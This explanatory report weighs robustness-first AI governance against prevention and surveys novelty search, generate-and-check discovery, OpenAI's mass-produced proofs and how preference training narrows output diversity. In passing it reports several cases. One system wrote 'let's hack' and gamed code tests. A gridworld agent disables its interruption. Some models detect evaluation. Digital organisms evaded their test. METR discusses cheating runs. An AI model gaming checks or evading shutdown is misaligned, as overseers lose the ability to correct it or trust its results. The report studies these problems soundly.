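# Do robustness-first approaches to AI sacrifice innovation or preserve it? Predictability, creativity and tail risk

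## What a robustness-first approach to AI is

A robustness-first approach to artificial intelligence is a way of governing the technology that assumes it will behave unexpectedly. Its supporters want AI systems and the firms, courts, regulators and users around them to work together to catch, correct and survive failures, rather than asking developers to prevent every failure before release. People usually contrast this approach with alignment, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes in its working sense as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

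The disagreement is older than AI. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called the two attitudes anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, and resilience, the capacity to withstand harm, recover and learn. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) places the camps in the AI dispute along a spectrum. At one end is the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious possible harm may justify restriction before anyone has proved it. At the other is an "innovation principle", which favours as little regulation as possible. Advocates of a robustness-first approach say that tolerating surprises protects discovery and the freedom to innovate. Their critics reply that some harm is irreversible, meaning that nobody can repair it or compensate for it, so it has to be prevented.

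### AI as a stem cell

Pedro A. Ortega argues for robustness in *Beyond Alignment* (2025), an essay on his website whose current version dates from 30 March 2025. Ortega founded Daios, a start-up working on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He earlier led the Safety Analysis Team at the AI laboratory DeepMind, so he is familiar with the programme he is arguing against.

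Ortega calls advanced AI a pluripotent technology, by analogy with stem cells that can develop into muscle, nerve, blood or virtually any other cell type. Depending on how people train and prompt it, one model can translate, write code, help with a diagnosis or compose music. Electricity is also a general technology, but its function is fixed: it supplies power. A spam filter or a chess program is more like a specialised cell, which does one job and behaves predictably. Versatility brings risks for both stem cells and AI. A stem cell that escapes control can turn into a cancer, and a general model can find a loophole in its instructions that its designers never considered. A system that adjusts to new data may also behave differently next month.

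This illustrates the problem well but is weaker as an argument for the remedy. The essay itself notes that organisms cope by keeping a tiny, heavily regulated reserve of pluripotent cells and committing nearly all the others to narrow jobs. Ortega concludes that greater adaptability calls for greater oversight, but one could as easily conclude that society should build mostly narrow systems and very few general ones, which would be prevention. Casper and Mindermann include limits on autonomy, generality or intelligence among the tools for systems that perform safety-critical functions, though they warn that ways of avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

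The argument against fixing values in advance is that designers of a system for open-ended tasks cannot list every act to forbid and every outcome to reward. Human values depend on context, and people disagree about them. Designers therefore use proxy goals, which are simpler targets that stand in for what they want. A capable system can meet a proxy goal while defeating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Casper and Mindermann describe a documented case in which an AI system found weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the intended problems. If a system also modifies itself, its interpretation of the designers' intent may drift. Ortega adds that even if strict control succeeded, enough rules would make the model inflexible, when flexibility was the reason for building it, and a small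 group of designers would choose the values for everyone else.

Much of this is sound, but it is aimed at an ideal that current alignment research mostly does not pursue. Casper and Mindermann point out that scientists still hardly understand what coherent "goals" or "values" today's systems have, if any, and that in practice researchers work on behaviour. They grant that human disagreement about how AI should behave has no final solution, but note that societies have accepted ways of living with disagreement, such as voting, and that developers now publish specifications of how their models ought to act. The objections do not rule out partial alignment of this kind, but they do establish that it will stay partial. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, likewise argues that a universally aligned general AI is no more realistic than a universally aligned human being, and that the attributes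 of general intelligence themselves give an agent the capacity for dangerous behaviour. This is at least as good a reason to be cautious about building such agents as it is to tolerate their unexpected behaviour.

Ortega proposes safeguards that mostly sit outside the model, instead of built-in values. Developers would stress-test their systems in varied scenarios, use red teams (people who attack a system to find out how it fails), and keep monitoring the systems' behaviour after release. Advanced systems would have a circuit breaker, a way to shut them down under certain conditions, modelled on the mechanism that pauses trading during a stock-market crash. Before a wide release, developers might have to work with regulators in a sandbox, a controlled setting that limits the damage from a failure. Firms would have to give up some secrecy about AI systems that influence millions of lives,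 because people can't monitor systems they aren't allowed to inspect.

Regulators would judge AI systems by their outcomes, so people would be accountable for harm a system causes even if it followed its stated objectives. The essay compares AI systems to children, who need care and supervision. In its view, the individuals who design, deploy and maintain these systems bear direct moral responsibility, and corporate limited liability should not shield those individuals.

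As Ortega insists, this approach is not laissez-faire. A sandbox restricts a system before release, just as the drug trials he offers as a model restrict a drug. The approach differs from a preventive one in where it puts most of its effort, and in releasing a system before anyone has shown that it will never misbehave.

The part of the essay most relevant to innovation is also the most thinly argued. Ortega calls unpredictability "the flip side of creativity and discovery" and argues from history that unpredictable human minds produced everything from the use of fire to spacecraft. Liberal societies built courts, markets, elections and the secret ballot, which limit the damage people do without re-engineering them to be reliable, and leave them free to surprise one another. For the same reason, he regards AI's growing power to predict human behaviour as a threat. This history shows that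 creativity and unpredictability have gone together in humans, but not that creativity needs unpredictability, or how much it needs. The essay also contains no measurements of either in machines.

### Two meanings of robustness

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" in a different sense. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues surveyed around 370 papers for *A.I. Robustness* (2024) and found the concept ill-defined across their field. Still, the definitions they collected share the idea that a robust model maintains its performance when something disturbs it. The disturbance may be natural, such as noise in an image taken in low light, or adversarial, meaning that an attacker has deliberately altered the input, often too slightly for a person to notice. One of their examples of a system that lacked robustness is the Tesla driving software that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

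Robustness has a strict definition for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Let f(x) be the category that the model assigns to an input x. The model is robust at x within a distance ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ no further than ε from x, so any variety in the answers within that range counts as failure. Engineers can measure the distance in several ways, for instance by counting the pixels that differ or by taking the largest change in any single pixel. They call the robustness certified when they can guarantee the result for every input in the range.

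Ortega once used the narrower sense himself. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper he co-wrote, sorts safety problems using two functions. The system observes and learns from the reward R, but never sees R*, which captures what the designers actually want. When R and R* are identical, the designers have asked for the right thing but must still achieve it under changed or hostile conditions, which is a robustness problem. When they differ, the designers have left something out, which is a specification problem. The organisers of a later ICLR workshop, *Safe Machine Learning*, adopted a related 2018 scheme that they credit to Ortega and others. In that scheme, robustness is "designing the system to withstand perturbations", while monitoring and the ability to interrupt a system come under a separate heading, assurance.

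By 2025 Ortega was applying robustness to AI and human society taken together, with monitoring and interruption among the chief means of achieving it. Other writers use separate terms for society's part. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* distinguishes safeguards applied to the model from adaptation, which takes effect downstream of it. Casper and Mindermann, whose document draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reserve robustness for the AI system and call the rest societal resilience. They gave societal resilience its own section in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions*, a summary of another international report, gives examples of resilience: stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond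 to novel threats. Ortega's position is distinctive because he puts resilience first, whereas Casper and Mindermann treat it as a complement to prevention.

This report uses "model reliability" for the degree to which an AI system behaves as expected across inputs and conditions, and keeps "robustness-first approach" for the wider sense. Model reliability is like good tyres, which stop a car from skidding, while the wider sense also covers crash barriers, which protect the driver if the car skids anyway. The question about model reliability is whether training for steady behaviour removes unusual and valuable answers along with the bad ones. A robustness-first approach can leave the model as varied as its makers like, and its drawbacks are instead the testing, monitoring, delay and liability it involves, and the harm that still gets through.

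Yet the outer layer depends on the inner one. Leike and colleagues showed this with an off switch in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of square cells. The agent has to cross a cell that has a 50% chance of halting it before it reaches its goal, but it can first make a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns the highest reward. A circuit breaker therefore works only on a system that does not learn to evade it. Stress tests depend on the model in a similar way. Casper and Mindermann report that some recent models can tell when they are being evaluated, which makes the results less reliable.

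### Predictability, creativity, innovation and tail risk

Predictability is the degree to which an observer can say beforehand what a system will do. It depends heavily on what the observer wants to know, because a system can be unpredictable in its details but quite predictable in the respect that matters. For example, a beginner playing a strong chess program can be nearly certain of losing but can hardly predict the program's moves.

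Creativity means producing results that are both new and useful. A cook who turns leftovers into a good dish that appears in no recipe book has been creative. Novelty alone does not count, because it is easy to produce at random. Picking ingredients by rolling dice also makes a new dish, but usually not one that anyone wants to eat.

Innovation means putting a new idea to use. The wheeled suitcase began as an idea and became an innovation only when factories made it and travellers bought it. Casper and Mindermann say that doubts about reliability and security are leading bottlenecks to adopting AI agents, and they call progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". If they are right, a more reliable model could be less creative and still lead to more innovation.

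Tail risk is a small chance of a loss far larger than the usual ones. A household budgets for a broken boiler but buys insurance against a fire that would destroy the house. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes a much graver case, the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll. Its expert designers expected a blast of 6 megatons, but it reached 15, two and a half times their estimate. The fallout caused a disputed number of deaths and seriously irradiated more than a thousand people.

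### Surprising outputs and surprising conduct

For the question of innovation, it helps to separate unpredictable outputs from unpredictable conduct, which Ortega treats as one thing. An unpredictable output is a surprising piece of text, code or design. If a model proposes a proof that no mathematician expected, somebody can check it line by line, and if it is wrong, the loss is the time spent checking. Unpredictable conduct is a surprising action, as when an agent told to tidy a folder deletes the backups as well. Casper and Mindermann define an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. They write that agents differ from earlier generative models in that they can act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. Those effects may occur before anyone has checked what the agent is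 doing.

In another gridworld, an agent can maximize its visible reward while behaving badly. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal cell, but a box stands in the way. On the shorter route, it pushes the box into a position it can never reverse, while the longer route lets it move the box back. Leike and colleagues penalize the irreversible push through a hidden function, R*, which deducts 5 points if the box is stuck against a wall and 10 if it is in a corner.

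The distinction between outputs and conduct is not clean. Code is an output until somebody runs it. Chatbots that only produce text have reinforced vulnerable people's harmful beliefs and plans, and Casper and Mindermann count suicides among the incidents. Some discoveries also require conduct, since an agent that runs experiments will have to do things nobody scripted. In all these cases, the key factor is whether a surprising output or action gets a competent check before it has consequences. Even so, the distinction allows a position between the camps, in which outputs can vary widely but conduct must stay within the task.

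### Three claims to test

Whether a robustness-first approach preserves innovation depends on three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The first is that discovery needs unpredictability, so a model predictable enough to satisfy cautious people would be too predictable to find anything new. This is plausible for a model's outputs but much less obvious for its conduct.

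Any innovation lost to prior restriction has to be weighed against what would have happened without the restriction, including the adoption that an industry loses after a disaster. Casper and Mindermann mention nuclear energy and space shuttles as fields in which high-profile incidents led to such losses.

The remaining claim, that people can correct failures in time, matters most because the approach fails if it is false, even if the other two are true. Ortega accepts that success depends on speed: "being reactive is only a sin if you react too slowly." He does not say how slow is too slow. The answer is bound to differ between a chatbot that its developer can withdraw in an afternoon and an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded its parameters.

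## How unpredictable search leads to discoveries

The best experimental support for the idea that discovery needs unpredictability comes from evolutionary computation, in which a computer improves designs by a process like breeding. It creates a population of candidates, scores them, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. The score usually comes from a fitness function, which measures how close a candidate is to the designer's goal. Rewarding progress towards the goal often works, but it fails on deceptive problems, where reaching the goal requires first moving away from it.

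*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a person's fingers when they try to pull them out. Pushing the fingers together frees them, but it looks like getting more stuck. A search that kept only the moves that brought visible progress would reject that one.

### Novelty search in a deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley built the same problem into a maze for a simulated robot. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm bred the networks, gradually making them more complex. In the goal-directed version, each network's fitness was f = b − d, where d is the robot's distance from the goal when time ran out and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. The hard maze had dead ends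 close to the goal. A network that steered the robot into one of them scored well and left many descendants, while a network that started along the longer, correct route scored badly and left few.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, has no fitness function. It rewards a robot for stopping somewhere that other robots have not. If x is the place where a robot stops, its novelty is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

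where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest stopping places of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their day. Novelty is therefore the average distance to the nearest neighbours. The hundredth robot to stop in the same dead end scores almost nothing, so the only way to keep scoring is to reach new parts of the maze, and one of those contains the goal. Nothing in the formula depends on where the goal is. The program compares each robot's position with the goal only to know when to stop searching.

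Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for goal-directed search. Lehman and Stanley also tried choosing the parents of each generation at random, which worked in 4 runs, so in this maze selecting by distance to the goal was no better than selecting at random. The random runs also show that disorder alone is not enough. Novelty search did well because it kept a record of the places it had reached and favored new ones. On an easier maze, novelty search and goal-directed search always succeeded, but goal-directed search needed about three times as many trials, 56,334 on average against 18,274.

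The method also helped a simulated two-legged robot learn to walk. A formula that rewards distance can favour robots that fall as far forward as possible, which is a poor start for walking. Under novelty search, once the population had used up the different ways of falling over, robots could only do something new by staying upright for a while. The robots it produced travelled 4.04 metres on average in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for goal-directed search. The best travelled 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8.

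In a further experiment, Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that robots could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-directed search in 2. There were endless new places to stop, and robots could reach most of them without learning to get through a maze. Novelty search was far more productive when the outer walls restricted it. The designers had also chosen what counted as new. When they compared robots by distance from the goal instead of by position, so that two robots in opposite corners could count as the same, novelty search solved the enclosed maze in only 11 of 40 runs. So the designers could not have predicted the route to the goal, but they had considerable control over what the search explored.

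In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less useful it is to measure progress towards it. History offers some support. A government that wanted faster messages in the 1780s would have paid for better horses, not for Luigi Galvani's experiments on frogs' legs, which led to the battery and eventually to the telegraph. But the researchers tested their idea on small problems, mazes and simulated legs, which they chose because they suspected those problems were deceptive. The results show that searching without a target can work much better than searching with one, but not how often real research problems are like this.

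### Surprises that people can learn from

A search can produce surprises for ever without producing anything interesting. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that excludes such searches. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, which might be designs, strategies or proofs. An observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E stands for its average over chance. The system is novel if

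for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, however much the observer has seen, an artefact that is even harder to predict always comes later. The system is learnable if

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is learnable to an observer if seeing more of the sequence always makes any given later artefact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for that observer if and only if it is both novel and learnable.

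The paper's main counterexample is a television showing random static. A viewer soon learns all there is to know about static and then sees nothing new. If someone keeps switching the set to a random channel, the viewer sees new things, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so there is nothing to learn. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from the designs and a sufficiently advanced alien would find nothing new in them. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, meets the definition for people. Professional players thought its moves improbable and improved by studying them, and with further training it still produced strategies that beat them.

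Besides unpredictability, this definition requires that people can make sense of a surprise afterwards. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system would stop being open-ended for humans if its products became too complex for anyone to understand. They also argued in 2024 that language models trained on a fixed body of data were not open-ended, because an observer who had learned the data would eventually stop being surprised. But they allowed that a model might keep recombining ideas usefully if an external measure of validity guided it.

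### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can control open-ended search without ruining it. In ordinary machine learning the designer specifies what the result should do, whereas in open-ended search the designer only sets conditions and incentives, which they compare to regulating an economy. The results can differ greatly from what the incentives reward. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced human beings, who use birth control and devote themselves to art and justice. Ecoffet and colleagues regard much of this divergence as good, but note that safety researchers usually try to prevent it in AI.

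They illustrate the tension with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In the first, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the second, a central agency tightly controls what scientists work on and restricts what they may tell one another. The second society would probably make slow progress. The first would make faster progress, but it might also discover and publish better ways to build biological or nuclear weapons.

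The comparison is useful, but it changes both the freedom to investigate and the freedom to publish. These are separate, and a third society could let scientists study nearly anything while checking dangerous findings before they spread. The example also describes only the extremes, so we cannot use it to estimate how much discovery moderate control would prevent. Ecoffet and colleagues admit that the existing evidence is inconclusive. Breeders turned foxes tame in 30 generations, which suggests that people can steer a creature after it has evolved. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads devastated wildlife without affecting the pest.

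One of their research proposals, selective discovery, is to find good designs without ever trying a catastrophic one. A simple test would be to run novelty search on a maze robot and collect as many new behaviours as possible without evaluating any that hit a wall. This is hard because a search normally identifies bad designs by trying them. Lehman and Stanley could allow up to 250,000 trials in a run because crashes in a simulation do no damage, whereas crashing a real robot would damage it.

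### Generating freely and checking strictly

Predictability and creativity need not conflict when candidates can be tested before they are used. A model proposes many candidates, and a separate program, the checker, tests each one and rejects the failures. The model's proposals can be erratic because nobody relies on one until it has passed. This method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and a minute to verify.

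The arithmetic is surprisingly favourable. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that is usually wrong can still be a reliable source of discoveries if it makes enough tries. Suppose it is right once in a thousand tries. A single try will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent tries is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, and the model will succeed five times on average.

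This depends on rejecting about 4,995 failures quickly. If a computer can check each candidate in one second, the whole batch takes less than an hour and a half. An expert who needs an hour for each would take about two and a half years of full-time work. The checker also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a thousand, about five bad answers will get through along with the five good ones, so about half of what it approves will be wrong.

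When the tries are actions, taking more of them also raises the chance of harm, by the same formula. If one try in 10,000 does serious damage before anyone can stop it, 5,000 tries have a 39% chance of doing so at least once. The formula assumes that the tries are independent. If the model keeps giving nearly the same answer, as models that have lost output diversity do, 5,000 tries may find little more than one would.

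Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early success for this approach with a language model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, which *Nature* published online in December 2023. The model wrote short programs, a second program ran them and discarded the invalid ones, and the best of the rest went back into the model's prompt as examples to improve on. One target was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions the best known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. A computer can quickly confirm that no three of them line up. Because FunSearch produced a program that builds the set, not just a list of points, mathematicians could read how the construction worked.

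AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applied the method to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes. It also produced a rule for scheduling jobs in data centres that, according to Google, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Engineers could test the rule on simulated workloads before using it on live machines. These successes came in areas where somebody could write an automatic test. Hughes and colleagues had noted in 2024 that FunSearch and similar systems worked in specific domains, and that nobody knew how to extend the evolution of programs to a more general setting.

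### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, and grouped them into 372 families of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general statement. Most are general proofs, which are harder to check than a set of points because every step must be correct.

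The output was cheap to produce. An average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. The success rate is less clear. They note that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, which suggests a rate of 9%. But according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published only the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved more. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. Willison (2026) had similarly complained that when OpenAI released ten results in the summer, it gave the approximate cost of the solutions but not the number of problems it had tried and failed to solve. Outsiders cannot estimate p without those numbers.

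About 42% of the 372 results (roughly 156) came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. One of these concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The claimed result is that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, which would be a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that someone outside OpenAI has reproduced the Lean check. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so it is unlikely to mean something other than what it appears to. The result is about as well verified as a machine check allows, but it is not typical, since OpenAI said it did not come from its standard procedure.

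The other 58% had no such check, and problems appeared at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October and revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, in those without a Lean proof.

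Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low number, but it counts only the errors found within a day. The way the error spread is more worrying. Leech and colleagues point out that another headline result, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two further unconfirmed manuscripts from the same release. An error in a rejected candidate harms nobody, but correcting an error in a result that other work builds on means correcting that work too. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should first have announced the manuscripts verified in Lean. That would have combined free generation with strict checking. Instead, OpenAI checked less than half of the results by machine and left much of the remaining work to mathematicians.

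People still need to check a valid Lean proof, because Lean verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but not that this statement matches the original problem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that match for the collection as a whole as of 10 October. The model's earlier solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, shows what can go wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does accurately reflect a solution, so the result probably holds. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

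Lean also cannot judge whether a result matters or is new. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. A year earlier, an OpenAI manager had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that the keeper of a list of Erdős problems had missed. The proofs in those papers could have been correct even though GPT-5 had discovered nothing new.

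It is also unclear whether people can learn from the results. The collection includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are very hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but the day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, told him that the proof felt like the work of someone on psychedelics. By Hughes and colleagues' definition, such a proof is novel for mathematicians but not yet learnable. Experts may well catch up, as Go players did with AlphaGo. Until then, the proof gives them few ideas for further work, even though it settles the conjecture.

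Later, on 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. They wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Mathematicians also complained about this, because outsiders cannot check a proof they are not allowed to read.

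### Missing checkers and loopholes

Mathematics is close to the ideal case, but checking is still the bottleneck. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Checking is harder in most other fields. To find out whether a new drug works, doctors have to give it to patients for months or years. No program can verify a school reform or a business strategy, and the people who try one out have to live with the result. In such fields, generating 5,000 proposals is little help if an institution can test only three.

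A checker that is easy to run also invites reward hacking, because a search powerful enough to make discoveries can also find the gaps in a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from that field. Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for speed over the ground, hoping that they would learn to walk. Some evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which counted as moving fast. In another case, a program had to repair faulty software that sorted lists. The tests checked only that the items in the output were in order, so the program made the software return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

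In a third case, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to eliminate mutations that made them copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test, so they passed it and then copied quickly again in the main population. No one designed this behaviour, which arose because selection favoured any organism that passed the test.

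The same process also produced results that delighted the researchers. In one experiment, they searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible, and assumed that some contact was unavoidable. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Like returning an empty list, this satisfied the stated test in a way the designers had not imagined. The gait is a discovery and the empty list a loophole because of what the designers wanted, which the test did not specify. So unless the test improves, a developer cannot stop a search from finding loopholes without also limiting its creativity.

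Loopholes also make it harder to measure what AI can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol vary greatly depending on how cheating is scored, and METR does not regard them as robust. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may hide an ability to do the task honestly.

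When their searches found loopholes, Sims, Ofria and the others noticed the odd results, rewrote the tests and ran the searches again. The loopholes caused them only some lost computer time and some embarrassment. An AI agent that looks for loopholes while working on a live network may do damage before anyone knows that the test needs rewriting, and some agents already have. The safety case against letting open-ended agents act freely starts from this risk.

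## What training for predictable behaviour does to creativity

Systems that generate candidates freely and check them strictly need those candidates to differ, but developers train most language models to give the answers that people expect and like. Researchers usually test how this affects creativity by measuring output diversity, or how much a model's answers to the same request differ. A model that always gives the same answer cannot offer a new one, but diversity is an imperfect measure because a model can also vary its answers by making some of them worse.

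### How preference training narrows the answers

A language model begins as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then align it, usually in three stages known together as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

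Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, state the usual goal of the last stage. For a request x and an answer y, the model tries to maximise

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β × KL,

where RM is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the model has moved from its fine-tuned version, and β sets the penalty for moving. It is a standard result that the ideal model under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(RM/β).

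Suppose someone asks a fine-tuned model for a metaphor about time. It compares time to a river in 40% of its answers, a thief in 30%, a weaver in 20% and a candle in 10%. People consider none of these a bad answer but slightly prefer the river, so the reward model scores it 0.1 higher than the other three, which tie. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, that lead multiplies the river's weight by e², or about 7.4. Once the probabilities add up to 100% again, the river has 83%, the thief 8%, the weaver 6% and the candle 3%. The chance of seeing the candle at least once in ten answers falls from 65% to about 25%.

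People who compare AI answers may prefer one because it is familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this systematic preference for familiar text as "typicality bias". If they have this bias, the answer that was already the most common gets extra reward for being common.

### Aligned models compared with their earlier versions

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, a small model by today's standards, to summarise Reddit posts. They had it write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts after supervised fine-tuning, and another 16 of each after RLHF. After RLHF, summaries of the same post contained far fewer different word sequences and were much closer in meaning, but they contradicted one another about as often as before.

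GPT-4 judged the RLHF model's summaries to be better than the fine-tuned model's, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which were not in the training data for the task. Kirk and colleagues call this a trade-off between diversity and generalisation, the ability to cope with unfamiliar inputs. They saw no meaningful difference in diversity when the models followed general instructions, though they suspect their measures work poorly on longer answers.

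Two further results complicate the explanation above. According to the formula, a larger β should preserve more variety, because it ties the model more closely to its starting point. But when Kirk and colleagues raised β, variety within each post's summaries fell further, and so did quality. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which real training may not reach. Kirk and colleagues also tried leaving the fine-tuned model unchanged and using the reward model only to pick the best of 16 candidates, which takes more computation to run. This produced better summaries than RLHF, and on the first two measures the summaries of different posts stayed about as varied as before or became more so. The result suggests that using human preferences to select among answers reduces variety less than using them to train the model.

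West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base model came fairly close to an even spread, while the aligned ones strongly favoured 7, as people do. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the aligned models spread their choices more evenly, but most often they repeated no number at all, whereas a truly random sequence of that length most often has three repeats.

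Code can easily generate random numbers, so West and Potts also tested the models on games in which predictable players lose. In their version of hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place, and an opponent who knew the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A player who chose at random would escape about 86% of the time. The larger base model escaped 75.5% of the time, while Meta's aligned version escaped 31% of the time. In rock paper scissors against a similar opponent, the base model lost 49% of rounds and Meta's aligned version lost 67%.

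The last test comes closest to creativity. People compared four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, written by the base model and two aligned models. On every topic, the poem rated most original came from the base model and the one rated most pleasant came from an aligned model. People's overall preferences were almost uncorrelated with originality (−0.08) and somewhat more correlated with pleasantness (0.34), so training on such preferences would reward pleasant poems. The test was small, with five poems per model on each topic. It also does not show that the base model was more creative in the full sense, since its poems had the lowest typical rank for overall preference.

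The comparison changes considerably when researchers count only high-quality outputs. By that measure, preference-tuned models are more diverse than base models, according to a 2025 result by Shypula and colleagues cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Some of a base model's extra variety evidently comes from low-quality outputs. Training also does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models vary more than the human writing they are meant to match, while others show mode collapse, repeating a few answers. It also finds that supervised fine-tuning can bring both kinds closer to human levels of variety. It reports that some model families lose most of their diversity in supervised fine-tuning and others in preference training, so RLHF is not always the main cause.

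### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

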